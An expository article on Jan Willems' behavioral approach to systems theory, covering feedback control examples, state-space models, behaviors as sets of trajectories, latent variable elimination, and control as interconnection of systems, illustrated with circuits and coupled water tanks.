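# Jan Willems' behavioral approach to systems theory and control as interconnection

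## The usual picture of control: plant, controller and signal flow

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with making a system, such as a heated house, an aircraft or a telephone amplifier, do what its designer wants. Its textbooks mostly describe a system as a device that turns inputs into outputs, and a controller as a second device that reads the outputs and chooses the inputs. The behavioral approach, which the Belgian system theorist Jan Willems (1939–2013) developed from the mid-1980s on, instead defines a system as the set of trajectories that its laws allow, where a trajectory is a record of how all the variables evolve over time. It does not sort the variables into inputs and outputs beforehand. Control then means joining a second system to the first, so that only the trajectories that both allow remain.

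Willems came to this view after about twenty years of working in the tradition he criticised. Born in Bruges, he took an engineering degree at Ghent in 1963 and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1968, with a dissertation on input/output stability. He taught at MIT until 1973, held a chair at the University of Groningen until 2003, and was then a guest professor in Leuven. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Willems recounts that in the mid-1980s he grew uneasy with input/output thinking as a framework for systems that interact with their surroundings. After an early paper in an Italian journal, he set out the behavioral approach at length in a three-part article in *Automatica* in 1986–87. He followed it with two papers in the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 1991 and 1997, a textbook with Jan Willem Polderman in 1998, and a long expository article in *IEEE Control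 Systems Magazine* in 2007. In the University of Groningen's *The legacy of Jan Willems* (2013), Harry Trentelman, a former doctoral student who became a professor at Groningen, places Willems in the second generation of the field's pioneers. The founders had worked at Bell Labs in the 1930s on amplifiers for telephone cables between California and New York.

### A furnace and its thermostat

A household furnace with a thermostat has all the parts of the usual picture of control. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, describes one on a winter morning when it is 50°F outside. At six o'clock the thermostat's setting steps up from 55°F to 65°F. The furnace lights and warms the room to slightly above 65°F. The furnace then goes out, the room cools to slightly below the setting, and the cycle repeats.

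The house is the *process*, and its room temperature is the *output*. Heat leaking through the walls and roof is a *disturbance*, an influence on the output that nobody chose. The furnace is the *actuator*, the device that can raise the output. Engineers call the process and actuator together the *plant*. A *sensor* measures the temperature, and the *controller* compares the reading with the desired value, the *setpoint*, and computes a command for the actuator. A wall thermostat contains both the sensor and the controller. *Feedback* means returning the measured output to the controller, which closes a loop because the furnace changes the temperature that the controller uses to compute its next command.

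What the loop buys is easiest to see in numbers, and for that Pearson turns to a car's cruise control. One degree of throttle is worth 10 mph, and a hill with a 1% grade costs 5 mph. Without feedback (*open-loop* control), the controller sets the throttle to a tenth of the desired speed r and leaves it there. On a grade of w percent the car then travels at r − 5w, so a driver who asks for 65 mph gets 60 on a 1% hill. With feedback (*closed-loop* control), the controller sets the throttle to ten times the difference between the desired speed and the measured speed y. Substituting this into the car's equation gives

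y = (100/101) r − (5/101) w.

The hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph, a hundredth as much as before. The drawback is a steady error on level ground, where the car does 64.4 mph instead of 65. More amplification in the loop would shrink both errors, but once the model includes the time a car takes to respond, too much can make the speed swing wildly, much as a public-address system squeals when its microphone picks up its own loudspeakers.

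### State, stability, poles and transfer functions

To say when the squeal sets in, one needs a model with time in it. The standard one is the input/state/output form,

x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx + Du,

where u stands for the inputs, y for the outputs, x for the state, x′ for the rate at which the state changes, and A, B, C and D for matrices of constants. The *state* is whatever one must know about the present in order to predict the future once the inputs are given. For a planet, that is its position and velocity; how it came to be there makes no difference.

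A crude model of the house needs one number. Let x be how many degrees warmer the house is than the air outside, and suppose that it loses a tenth of this difference per hour. Replace the on/off furnace by a heater with adjustable output u, counted in degrees per hour. Then

x′ = −0.1x + u, y = x.

With the heater off, the difference shrinks as e^(−0.1t), with t in hours, so a house that starts 20 degrees warmer than the outdoors is about 7 degrees warmer after ten hours. A system is *stable* if its state decays to zero like this when the inputs are zero. The rate in the exponent, here −0.1, is the system's *pole*. A system with more state variables generally has more poles. They are the eigenvalues of the matrix A, except any that the input cannot excite or that do not affect the output. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the system is stable. If a pair of them is complex,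 the system oscillates as it settles or grows.

Feedback moves the pole. If the controller sets u = 0.9(r − y), where r is the desired difference from the outdoors, the equation becomes x′ = −x + 0.9r. The pole is now at −1, so the house settles ten times faster than it would by itself, but at 0.9r, with the same kind of standing error as the car. If the comparison is reversed, with u = 0.2(y − r), the heater's output rises as the room warms. The pole is then at +0.1, and any departure from balance grows. Choosing a controller to put the poles where the designer wants them is called *pole placement*, one of the classical problems that Willems later recast.

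The *transfer function* describes the same system without using its state. For a system that starts from zero, it is the factor G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B + D, which multiplies an input of the form e^(st) to give the corresponding part of the output. For the house it is 1/(s + 0.1). A constant input has s = 0, where the factor is 10, so heating at one degree per hour holds the house ten degrees above the outdoors. The factor is small for inputs that alternate quickly, because the house smooths them out, and infinite at the pole, s = −0.1. A differentiator, a device that outputs the rate of change of its input, has the transfer function s, which grows without limit as the input alternates faster. Engineers call a transfer function *proper* if it stays finite in that limit, so the differentiator's transfer function is not proper.

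The input/output descriptions came first. Willems (2008), in *Modeling Interconnected Systems*, traced them to Oliver Heaviside and Norbert Wiener, and dated the shift to the state form to Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. The older descriptions had failed to deal with initial conditions, such as the temperature of the house at the start. The state form handled these, as well as nonlinear systems and systems whose laws change with time. In the same lecture, Willems called it "very effective and fruitful" for modeling and control.

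### The diagram of "intelligent control"

The picture that Willems argued against puts these elements into one diagram. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, called it "intelligent control" and placed it at the center of present-day control theory. The plant is a box with two kinds of input and two kinds of output. *Control inputs* come from the controller, while *exogenous inputs* (disturbances, setpoints and reference signals) come from outside. The outputs are *measurements*, which go to the controller, and *to-be-controlled variables*, which the designer cares about.

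The measured variables can differ from the to-be-controlled variables, even in home heating. If the thermostat hangs in a living room with a lit fireplace, as in one of Pearson's examples, a person working in the study stays cold even though the thermostat measures the living room temperature correctly. The designer may also include the control input among the to-be-controlled variables, to penalise excessive use of the heater.

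The controller, typically a microprocessor or similar device, closes the loop by using an algorithm to turn sensor readings into commands for the actuators. In this diagram, the dynamics of the sensors and actuators are usually part of the plant, so the controller only processes information. The core of the subject therefore appears to be inventing clever algorithms. Control also differs from signal processing because it uses a system's own outputs to determine its inputs. In signal processing, according to Willems (1998), one can reasonably treat the input as given.

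In the 1997 paper, Willems called the picture deep and very appealing. He traced it from the modern reading of Watt's regulator through Harold Black's feedback amplifier and Wiener's cybernetics to adaptive and robust control. He picked out three of its features because a common controller, the spring-and-damper mechanism that closes a door, has none of them.

*Plant and controller are unequal.* The controller is there to govern the plant, and an observer can tell which box is which. Willems added that this asymmetry partly disappears once the loop is closed, because every signal then depends on every other.

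*Differentiating a measurement is bad practice* because sensors are noisy and differentiation amplifies fast noise. Suppose a thermometer's error is 0.01 sin(100t) degrees, with t in seconds. The error never exceeds a hundredth of a degree, but its first derivative reaches 1 degree per second and its second derivative reaches 100 degrees per second squared. A controller that differentiates twice would act mostly on noise. Textbook designs therefore tend to avoid controllers whose transfer function is not proper.

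*The plant and controller can be connected at any moment.* If the sensor signal drops out for a while, the control input can go to a default value, and the controller can resume when the signal returns. Similarly, a thermostat can be switched on whatever the temperature of the house.

### A port that can be driven from either side

Willems objects to the arrows in signal-flow diagrams, which label every variable of every box as an input or an output. Many physical devices have no such labels. His example in the 1997 paper is the port of an electrical circuit, a pair of terminals with a voltage V across them and a current I flowing through them.

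A small circuit is enough to make the point. Put a one-ohm resistor in series with a one-farad capacitor, and connect a second one-ohm resistor across the capacitor. Let x be the capacitor's voltage. If a current source drives the port, the circuit obeys

x′ = −x + I, V = x + I,

with current as input and voltage as output. If a voltage source drives it, the same circuit obeys

x′ = −2x + V, I = −x + V,

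with the roles exchanged. Both are correct models in the standard form. Eliminating x from either pair leaves one and the same relation between the port variables, V′ + V = I′ + 2I, and nothing in that relation marks one of them as the cause.

Even the pole depends on which variable is chosen as the input. With current as the input, the pole is −1, because zero current means an open port and the capacitor discharges through one resistor. With voltage as the input, it is −2, because zero voltage means a short circuit and the capacitor discharges through both resistors. So "the pole of this circuit" has no meaning until someone decides what to attach to the port.

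Willems gave two reasons for refusing to decide in advance which variables are inputs. The practical reason is that a component's connections within a larger system determine which of its variables act as inputs. He found the second reason simpler and more convincing. If a physical system has no natural direction of signal flow, a model that suggests one is likely to cause problems, even if the mathematics is correct. His *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems* extends the point to physical laws in general. The gas law and Newton's second law specify which values of the variables can occur together, without stating that some variables cause the others.

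The variables of every linear system with constant coefficients can be divided into inputs and outputs in at least one way. Willems thought this theorem helped to explain why control engineers saw nothing to lose by starting from inputs and outputs. But the division need not be unique. Zerz (2008) writes in *Behavioral Systems Theory*, a survey of the field, that the division is derived from the system's law, which in general allows several valid readings of cause and effect. The choice matters little for a single circuit on a bench, but it starts to matter when parts are joined and the labels chosen for one part clash with those chosen for its neighbour.

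Despite these objections, Willems did not consider the usual picture wrong. Some devices, especially logic circuits, do have a real direction of signal flow, and he regarded the input/output description as often essential for them. At the end of his 1997 discussion of the door mechanism, he called intelligent control an "extremely useful and important way of thinking about many control problems", but he objected to treating it as the definition of control. He was less favorable in the later *Remarks*, granting only that thinking in inputs and outputs may suit signal processing and some parts of feedback control, and calling it misleading as a way to model physical systems. By his own account in 1997, his colleagues had already broadly accepted his argument about modeling, but were much less persuaded by his argument about control.

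## A system as the set of trajectories its laws allow

To define a system without referring to inputs and outputs, Willems started from the general idea of a mathematical model, before introducing time. In *Introduction to Mathematical Systems Theory*, Polderman and Willems (1998) ask what mathematical structure we obtain when we accept a formula as an adequate description of a phenomenon. Their answer, which Lynch (2023) reproduces in *Introduction to Introduction to Mathematical Systems Theory*, is that a model is an "exclusion law", under which some things are possible and all others are impossible.

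Formally, the *universum* is the set of all outcomes conceivable before anyone imposes a law, and the *behavior* is the subset that the model allows. For a one-ohm resistor, an outcome is a pair of numbers, the voltage V in volts and the current I in amperes. The universum is the plane of all such pairs, and Ohm's law restricts it to the line V = I. Two volts with two amperes is in the behavior, but two volts with three amperes is not. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Willems treats the ideal gas law the same way, as the set of all combinations of pressure, volume, quantity and temperature that satisfy PV = kNT.

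A model that excludes nothing has the whole universum as its behavior and is worthless. Rapisarda and Willems (2006) equate a sharper model with a smaller behavior in their lecture slides, *The Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*. If we know only that a resistor cannot deliver energy, we can exclude the half of the plane where voltage V and current I have opposite signs. Ohm's law excludes everything but a line. A smaller behavior is better only if the excluded outcomes do not occur, and one accurately measured pair off the line would refute the model.

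### Whole histories as outcomes

In a dynamical system, an outcome is a whole trajectory, not the values of the variables at one instant. Willems therefore defined a dynamical system as a triple

Σ = (T, W, B).

T is the *time set*, usually the real numbers, or the integers if time moves in steps. W is the *signal space*, the set of values the variables can take at an instant. B is the *behavior*, a set of functions from T to W. The set of all such functions is the *universum*, written W^T. For a point of mass m moving under a force, T is the real line, and W is the set of all pairs of a force vector F and a position vector q. The behavior consists of all histories (F, q) that satisfy Newton's second law, F = mq″.

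A behavior can be specified without a differential equation. Kepler's laws state that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of the ellipse's long axis. Here W is three-dimensional space, and B is the set of all motions with these properties. An astronomer can check a proposed orbit against these laws without solving an equation. Willems (1998) used this example in *Open Dynamical Systems and their Control*, while granting that differential equations are by far the most common way to specify a behavior.

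Newton's law of gravitation describes the same phenomenon with a differential equation. For a body attracted by a fixed Sun, it allows every motion that Kepler's laws allow, as well as parabolic and hyperbolic paths, on which the body passes the Sun once and never returns. Kepler's model therefore rules out more motions, which makes it more informative about planets but false for some comets.

The definition also covers hard limits on motion. Lorch and Tan (2018), in *The Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, a commentary on Willems' 2007 article, imagine a pendulum that swings next to a region filled with cement. A function from the pendulum's position to the contact force describes how the bob bounces, but it does not capture the simpler fact that the bob can never be inside the cement. To capture that fact, a behavior only has to exclude the trajectories that pass through the cement.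 Lorch and Tan also point out that a behavior only separates possible trajectories from impossible ones, without assigning them probabilities.

### Manifest and latent variables in a small circuit

Modelers rarely derive the behavior they want in one step. They first write down laws for the parts of a system, and these laws contain auxiliary variables. Willems called these variables *latent*, and the variables the modeler wants to describe *manifest*.

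Take a one-ohm resistor and a one-farad capacitor in series, with a voltage V across the pair and a current I through it. Let V_R be the voltage across the resistor and V_C the voltage across the capacitor. The laws are

V = V_R + V_C, V_R = I, V_C′ = I.

Voltages in series add up, the resistor obeys Ohm's law, and the capacitor's voltage rises at a rate proportional to the current flowing into it. The circuit interacts with its surroundings only through V and I, so V_R and V_C are latent variables.

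The *full behavior* is the set of all histories (V, I, V_R, V_C) that satisfy the three laws. The *manifest behavior* is the set of all port histories (V, I) that can be combined with at least one internal history (V_R, V_C) to form a member of the full behavior.

This description still mentions the inside, but for this circuit one can get rid of it by hand. Differentiating the law for the total voltage gives V′ = V_R′ + V_C′. Ohm's law turns V_R′ into I′, and the capacitor's law turns V_C′ into I. The result is

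V′ = I′ + I.

Every possible history of the port therefore satisfies this equation. Conversely, every V and I that satisfy it are possible, because we can choose V_R = I and V_C = V − I. These two voltages add up to V, Ohm's law holds, and V_C′ = V′ − I′ = I, which is the capacitor's law. The equation therefore describes the manifest behavior exactly. The behavior includes a constant current of one ampere with V = 1 + t, which charges the capacitor steadily, and V = 3 with no current, which is a charged capacitor left disconnected. It excludes a rising voltage V = t with no current.

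Latent variables appear in most fields that use models. In Rapisarda and Willems' economic example, the modeler wants to relate a product's sales to its production, and introduces the price only to explain the mechanism. One curve relates price to demand and another relates price to supply. The possible pairs of demand and supply are those for which a single price fits both curves. In Willems' example of an insulated metal bar, the manifest variables are the temperatures and heat flows at the two ends, and the latent variable is the temperature profile between them. The state x in the standard input/state/output form is also a latent variable.

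### One behavior, many sets of equations

Rapisarda and Willems write in one of their slides that "the behavior is all there is." On this view, equations are only a way of writing the behavior down, and different equations can describe the same system.

The most developed part of the theory concerns *linear time-invariant* systems. A system is linear if sums and multiples of its trajectories are again trajectories, and time-invariant if shifting a trajectory earlier or later gives another trajectory. Willems worked mainly with those that linear differential equations with constant coefficients describe. Collect all the variables in a vector w, and move all the terms to one side:

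R₀w + R₁w′ + R₂w″ + … = 0.

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are matrices of constants. With the abbreviation R(ξ) = R₀ + R₁ξ + R₂ξ² + …, where the symbol ξ stands for one differentiation, the equations become

R(d/dt)w = 0.

Willems called this a *kernel representation*, since mathematicians call the set of things that an operator sends to zero its kernel. R is a matrix whose entries are polynomials. Each row is an equation and each column belongs to a variable. For the circuit, w = (V, I) and

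R(ξ) = [ξ  −(ξ + 1)],

which is shorthand for V′ − I′ − I = 0.

A linear and time-invariant set of trajectories is not always the solution set of linear equations with constant coefficients. In discrete time, for example, the sequences that are zero at all but finitely many instants form a linear and time-invariant set, but no system of linear difference equations with constant coefficients has exactly these sequences as its solutions. According to Zerz, such equations do exist in discrete time if the set is also *complete*. In Willems' formulation, this means that whenever a sequence of trajectories in the set converges at each instant, the set also contains the limit. In 2008, Zerz described the corresponding question for continuous time as still partly open.

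Two sets of equations describe the same system when they allow the same trajectories. For the circuit, writing 2V′ = 2I′ + 2I instead of V′ = I′ + I changes nothing. Adding the derivative, V″ = I″ + I′, to the original equation also changes nothing, because every trajectory that satisfies the original satisfies its derivative. Replacing the original with its derivative enlarges the behavior, because the derivative only requires V′ − I′ − I to be constant, not zero. For example, V = t with I = 0 satisfies V″ = I″ + I′, since both sides are zero, but violates V′ = I′ + I.

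The general test appears in *State Maps for Linear Systems*. The equations R₁(d/dt)w = 0 and R₂(d/dt)w = 0 have the same behavior if and only if there are polynomial matrices F₁ and F₂ with

R₁ = F₁R₂ and R₂ = F₂R₁.

One must be able to derive each set of equations from the other by differentiating, scaling and adding. The derivative of the circuit's law fails this test because recovering the original law would require integration, which corresponds to multiplying by 1/ξ, and 1/ξ is not a polynomial.

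If neither set contains redundant equations, the test simplifies to R₁ = FR₂, where F is *unimodular*, a square polynomial matrix whose inverse is also polynomial. Adding the derivative of one equation to another corresponds to such a matrix, because subtracting the derivative undoes it. For a single equation, F can only be a nonzero number, so V′ = I′ + I is, up to such a factor, the only single equation in V and I that describes the circuit's behavior.

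The test holds when all smooth functions are admitted as candidate trajectories, but Willems noted that it fails when only functions that vanish outside a bounded time interval are admitted. In the circuit, the differentiated law allows V′ − I′ − I to be any constant. If V and I vanish outside a bounded interval, that constant must be zero, so the law and its derivative allow the same trajectories.

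### The elimination theorem

It was not obvious that eliminating V_R and V_C would leave a differential equation. The manifest behavior is the set of histories for which matching histories of the latent variables exist, and such a definition need not reduce to an equation. For example, if a nonlinear model consists of w = ℓ² with ℓ latent, eliminating ℓ leaves the inequality w ≥ 0.

For linear time-invariant differential systems, however, elimination always works. Write the laws as

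R(d/dt)w = M(d/dt)ℓ,

with w the manifest variables, ℓ the latent ones, and R and M polynomial matrices. The *elimination theorem* states that there is always a polynomial matrix R′ such that the manifest behavior is exactly the set of solutions of R′(d/dt)w = 0. The prime in R′ marks a new matrix here, not a derivative.

Willems derived the theorem from a result about solvability called the fundamental principle. For a fixed history of the manifest variables, the left side is known, and the question is whether some ℓ satisfies the equations. If a combination of the equations, with derivatives allowed, cancels all the latent variables, then the same combination of the left sides must be zero for a solution to exist. By the fundamental principle, a solution exists whenever all such conditions hold.

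In the circuit, the laws in this form are V = V_R + V_C, I = V_R and I = V_C′. To cancel the latent variables, take Ohm's law differentiated, add the capacitor's law, and subtract the derivative of the voltage sum. The right sides give

V_R′ + V_C′ − (V_R′ + V_C′) = 0,

and the left sides give I′ + I − V′. Setting this to zero yields V′ = I′ + I again. Every other combination that cancels V_R and V_C follows from this one by scaling and differentiation, so the port has no further laws.

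Elimination matters more when there are many latent variables. Rapisarda and Willems model a circuit in which a resistor and a capacitor in series sit in parallel with a coil and another resistor in series. Writing the law of each component and connection introduces 24 latent voltages and currents for four manifest variables, the voltage and current at each of two external terminals. Elimination leaves two equations. One requires the currents into the two terminals to add to zero. The other is a differential equation that links the voltage between the terminals to the current. This equation is second-order for most component values but first-order if the two branches have the same time constant. In that case, measurements at the terminals no longer determine the currents and voltages inside the circuit.

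Elimination generally reduces the number of equations to at most the number of manifest variables but introduces higher derivatives. Willems mentioned effective computer-algebra methods for doing this. He also reported that the elimination theorem extends to linear partial differential equations with constant coefficients, where the fundamental principle is a deep result, and to certain linear systems with time-varying coefficients. It does not extend to nonlinear systems in general.

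### Free variables and independent laws

The law V′ = I′ + I does not label V or I as an input, but Zerz shows how to derive the labels from such a law. A variable is *free* if, whatever time path we choose for it, the behavior contains a trajectory in which it follows that path.

The voltage V is free in the circuit, because the equation I′ + I = V′ has a solution for the current I whatever voltage is applied to the port. The current is also free, because for any I, the voltage V = I + ∫I dt satisfies the law. But V and I cannot both be chosen freely at once. For example, the voltage cannot stay at zero while the current stays at one ampere, because the current would charge the capacitor.

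Counting shows how much freedom there is. Let q be the number of variables and p the number of *independent* laws, which is the rank of the matrix R. The largest number of variables that one can choose freely at the same time is

m = q − p.

For the circuit, q = 2, p = 1 and m = 1. Adding the redundant equation V″ = I″ + I′ gives R a second row but leaves its rank at one. The numbers p and m are therefore properties of the behavior, however many equations describe it.

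An *input* is a set of m variables that are jointly free, and the remaining p variables are the *output*. The inputs determine the outputs up to a finite number of constants, which are set by the initial conditions. If the circuit's voltage is always zero, for example, its law becomes I′ + I = 0, so the current is ce^(−t), where only the constant c is undetermined.

A system with no free variables is *autonomous*. It has as many independent laws as variables, so m = 0. For linear time-invariant systems, Zerz lists several properties, each equivalent to autonomy. One is that the behavior has finite dimension, so finitely many constants determine a trajectory. Another is that any trajectory that is zero before time zero stays zero. The circuit lacks this property because it can be at rest until someone connects a battery.

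Willems calls a system autonomous if the past of each trajectory determines its future. Zerz remarks that a true behaviorist would start from a property of the trajectories like this one and derive the absence of free variables. The definition also covers nonlinear systems, such as a planet obeying Kepler's laws, where any stretch of the orbit determines the rest. For partial differential equations, some of the equivalences fail. The temperature along an infinitely long bar without heat sources has no free variables, since one law governs one variable, but no finite list of constants is enough to specify a solution.

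Whether a variable is free depends on which time paths are allowed. For a capacitor alone, with V′ = I, any smooth voltage is possible, but a voltage that jumps would require an infinite current. If paths may contain steps, only the current is free. Willems distinguished these two notions of freedom in his 1997 paper and showed that every linear time-invariant differential system has at least one choice of inputs that is free even when steps are allowed, which amounts to having a proper transfer function. In the circuit with the resistor, the current and the voltage each meet this stricter condition, because a jump of one volt in V produces a jump of one ampere in I.

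### State as what the past leaves behind

In the behavioral approach, a state is a latent variable that has to be found, whereas the usual approach includes it in the model from the start. A latent variable x is a state if, whenever two allowed trajectories A and B have the same value of x at some moment, following A up to that moment and B afterwards gives another trajectory that the laws allow. The value of x must therefore contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

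In the circuit, V − I is a state. It equals the capacitor's voltage, V_C, but one can compute it from measurements at the port. Let A be the trajectory V = 3 and I = 0, which describes a charged capacitor with nothing connected to the port. Let B be the trajectory V = 0 and I = −3e^(−t), which describes a capacitor discharging through a wire across the port. At time zero, V − I is 3 in both. Following A until time zero and B from then on describes someone connecting the wire at time zero. The voltage drops at once from 3 to 0 and the current from 0 to −3, but V − I stays continuous, so the law allows the combined trajectory.

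The circuit cannot follow A until time zero and then continue with V = 0 and I = 0, because V − I would have to fall from 3 to 0 instantly, which no finite current can cause. This also shows that the resistor's voltage, V_R, is not a state. It is zero both in A and in a circuit at complete rest, but the circuit cannot switch instantly from A to rest.

The combined histories contain jumps, so the derivatives in V′ = I′ + I do not exist at the moment of switching. In the lecture *State Construction and Subspace Identification*, Willems described the conflict between switching trajectories and a definition that admits only smooth functions as notorious. One solution is to use an integrated form of the law, which makes sense for histories with jumps because it requires only that V − I change between any two moments by the integral of the current.

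A system's state dimension, n, is the smallest number of state variables that suffices for it. The pair (V − I, I) is also a state for the circuit, but its second component is unnecessary, so n = 1. For a linear system with a kernel representation that has no redundant rows, n is the highest degree among the determinants of the square blocks formed from p columns of R. For the circuit, these blocks are the single entries ξ and −(ξ + 1), both of degree one.

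The familiar form of state equations follows from the switching property. The lecture states that a complete discrete-time system has this property exactly when its laws can be written using x at the present and next instants and w only at the present instant. For the circuit, with x = V − I, the continuous-time counterpart is x′ = I and V = x + I, which involve x and its first derivative but no derivatives of V or I.

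Rapisarda and Willems ask why engineers should want to deduce the state, "of all things", when the state is a derived notion and not a physical one. In the circuit the state is a physical voltage, but the definition does not require this. *The Intrinsic State Variable in Fundamental Lemma and Its Use in Stability* (2025) constructs a state variable from recorded trajectories, without prior knowledge of which variables cause which.

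### Whether choosing inputs first loses anything

The theorem that every linear time-invariant differential system admits a division into inputs and outputs invites the objection that nothing is lost by making the division first. As far as the set of trajectories is concerned, the objection is right. The circuit has two input/state/output descriptions, both with x = V − I:

| | Current as input | Voltage as input |
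|---|---|---|
| State equations | x′ = I, V = x + I | x′ = −x + V, I = V − x |
| Transfer function | (s + 1)/s | s/(s + 1) |
| Pole | 0 | −1 |
| With the input at zero | x stays constant | x decays as e^(−t) |

Both descriptions allow exactly the histories with V′ = I′ + I, and both give p = m = n = 1. But each adds a choice of input, which the law does not contain. The pole depends on that choice, as it did for the earlier circuit with two resistors, and here stability does too. The circuit is stable with the voltage as input but not with the current as input, since a charged capacitor keeps its charge when no current flows.

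Willems replied that the division into inputs and outputs is not unique and depends on what the system is connected to. A battery across the port sets the voltage and a current source sets the current, but a two-ohm resistor sets neither. Counting current into the circuit as positive, the resistor requires V = −2I, which together with V′ = I′ + I gives 3I′ + I = 0. The current decays as e^(−t/3), and the combined system is autonomous, meaning it has no input. A modeler who describes the circuit before knowing its surroundings has no basis for choosing among these cases. Willems therefore accepted that a division may emerge after one has studied the behavior, but rejected it as the starting point of a theory.

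The theorem is also limited to linear systems with time as the only independent variable. Lorch and Tan recount Willems' example of a particle that moves on the surface of a sphere, with its velocity as the natural input and its position as the natural output. At each position, the possible velocities are those tangent to the sphere, so the range of the input changes with the output. The set of possible position and velocity pairs is therefore not the product of the sphere with a fixed space of velocities that the usual form requires.

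Lorch and Tan use the example to criticize Willems' definition of a system with latent variables. The definition also starts from a product, the manifest values times the latent values, so they conclude that it cannot represent a system whose full state space is not a product. This criticism seems too strong, because Willems' full behavior is a *subset* of the histories in the product. Positions and velocities can range over all vectors in three-dimensional space, and the laws can exclude positions off the sphere and velocities that are not tangent to it. The input/output form cannot be fixed this way, because an input has to be free.

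Even for linear systems, the sensible division into inputs and outputs can differ between parts that look alike from outside. In his *Remarks*, Willems considers mechanical parts with two pins and a force acting on each pin. If the part is a massless spring, the two forces must balance, so they cannot both be inputs, but the pins can be moved independently. If the part is a rigid block with mass, the forces are independent and can both be inputs, while the positions of the pins are tied together. Each part has four variables, two positions and two forces, and two independent laws, so m = 2 in both cases. Always treating forces as inputs and positions as outputs would work for the block but not for the spring.

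## Joining systems by sharing variables

Which variables of a system act as inputs depends on what the system is connected to. The behavioral approach therefore needs a definition of connection that does not already mention inputs, and Willems found one in the intersection of sets. If two systems have the same variables and the behaviors B₁ and B₂, their *interconnection* is the system with the behavior

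B₁ ∩ B₂.

The behavior of the interconnected system is the intersection of the two systems' behaviors, meaning the trajectories that both sets of laws allow. In the circuit with a two-ohm resistor across its port, only decaying currents satisfied both the circuit's law and the resistor's. To describe the interconnection, one combines the two systems' equations into a single list. The order of the systems doesn't matter in an intersection, so Willems treats plant and controller symmetrically when he defines control as a case of interconnection.

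Most connected systems share only some of their variables. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, explain how the definition covers them. If one system relates a to b and another relates b to c, both can be treated as systems in a, b and c, where the first leaves c unrestricted and the second leaves a unrestricted. The connected system is their intersection. If b matters only as the link, it becomes a latent variable. A pair (a, c) is then possible if, for some b, the first system allows (a, b) and the second allows (b, c). Mathematicians call this the *composition of relations*.

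Feeding one system's output into another's input is *composition of functions*, a special case of composing relations by sharing variables. If b = 2a and c = b + 1, both kinds of composition give c = 2a + 1. If instead the two laws are b = a² and b = c², then b is the natural output of both systems, so there is no input to connect it to. The relations still compose, giving a² = c².

### Terminals

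Physical parts meet at *terminals*, such as wires, pins and pipe openings. A terminal usually carries two variables, and joining two terminals of the same kind imposes two constraints:

| Kind of terminal | Become equal | Sum to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical wire | potentials | currents |
| Mechanical pin | positions | forces |
| Pipe opening | pressures | flows |
| Thermal contact | temperatures | heat flows |

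The quantities in the last column are positive when they enter a part or act on it, and what leaves one part enters the other.

These constraints often tie an input to an input. Take two masses with positions q₁ and q₂. Outside forces G₁ and G₂ act on them, as do forces F₁ and F₂ at the pins where a welder will join them:

M₁q₁″ = G₁ + F₁, M₂q₂″ = G₂ + F₂.

For each mass alone, the forces are the natural inputs and the position is the natural output. The weld requires q₁ = q₂ and F₁ + F₂ = 0, so it equates two outputs and ties two inputs together. Adding the equations of motion gives (M₁ + M₂)q″ = G₁ + G₂. To draw the weld as a signal-flow graph, an engineer has to reverse one mass, making position its input and force its output, F₂ = M₂q″ − G₂. That block differentiates its input twice, so its transfer function is not proper. If the masses are identical, there is also no reason to reverse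 one rather than the other. Willems found it damning that signal-flow graphs could not treat such an ordinary connection symmetrically.

### Two tanks and a pipe

Willems called his modeling procedure *tearing, zooming and linking*. Tearing divides a system into parts, zooming supplies the laws of each part, and linking adds the constraints where the parts connect. If a part is still too complicated for known physical laws, the modeler tears it again, so Lorch and Tan write the procedure as a short computer program that calls itself.

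A graph records how the parts are joined. Its vertices are the parts, its edges are pairs of joined terminals, and its *leaves*, edges with one loose end, are the terminals that remain open to the surroundings. An edge joins only two terminals, so where three wires meet, Willems treats the junction as a separate part with three equal potentials and three currents that sum to zero. Classical circuit theory instead puts the components on the edges, which suits two-terminal components such as resistors and capacitors but doesn't naturally fit a transistor, which has three terminals.

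Willems demonstrated the procedure on two water tanks joined by a pipe, each with a second opening to the outside. Tearing gives three parts: left tank, pipe and right tank. Let s(z) be the square root with its sign kept, so that s(4) = 2 and s(−4) = −2. In slightly changed notation, the left tank obeys

A_L h_L′ = f_L + f₁,
b_L f_L = s(p_L − p₀ − ρh_L),
c f₁ = s(p₁ − p₀ − ρh_L).

The tank has floor area A_L and water level h_L. The pressure and inflow are p_L and f_L at its outer opening, and p₁ and f₁ at its opening towards the pipe. The air pressure is p₀, ρ converts a water level into a pressure, and b_L and c measure how narrow the openings are. The top line is conservation of mass. The other two come from Bernoulli's law, by which the flow through an opening is proportional to the square root of the pressure difference across it.

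The right tank obeys the same laws, with level h_R, pressure p₄ and inflow f₄ on the pipe side, and p_R and f_R at its outer opening. The pipe, with p₂ and f₂ at its left end and p₃ and f₃ at its right end, obeys

f₂ + f₃ = 0, p₂ − p₃ = αf₂.

Water that enters one end leaves the other, and the flow is proportional to the pressure drop. Linking adds four constraints:

p₁ = p₂, f₁ + f₂ = 0, p₃ = p₄, f₃ + f₄ = 0.

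There are now fourteen variables and twelve equations, which leaves two variables for the surroundings to determine. These might be the two outer pressures, but someone could just as well close the outer openings, which sets both outer flows to zero.

The model is complete at this point, and the rest is elimination. Write g for the flow from left to right through the pipe, so that f₂ = f₄ = g and f₁ = f₃ = −g. Solving the opening laws for the pressures gives p₁ = p₀ + ρh_L − c²g|g| and p₄ = p₀ + ρh_R + c²g|g|. Substituting these into the pipe's law yields

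ρ(h_L − h_R) = αg + 2c²g|g|.

The right side increases with g, so each difference in level produces exactly one flow, from the higher water to the lower. In units where ρ = α = 1 and c² = ½, a difference of 2 drives a flow of 1, and a difference of 6 drives a flow of 2. The tank levels then satisfy A_L h_L′ = f_L − g and A_R h_R′ = f_R + g. We can also eliminate the levels, because the law of each outer opening gives the level in terms of the pressure and flow there. This leaves two equations in p_L, f_L, p_R and f_R, with all ten internal variables eliminated.

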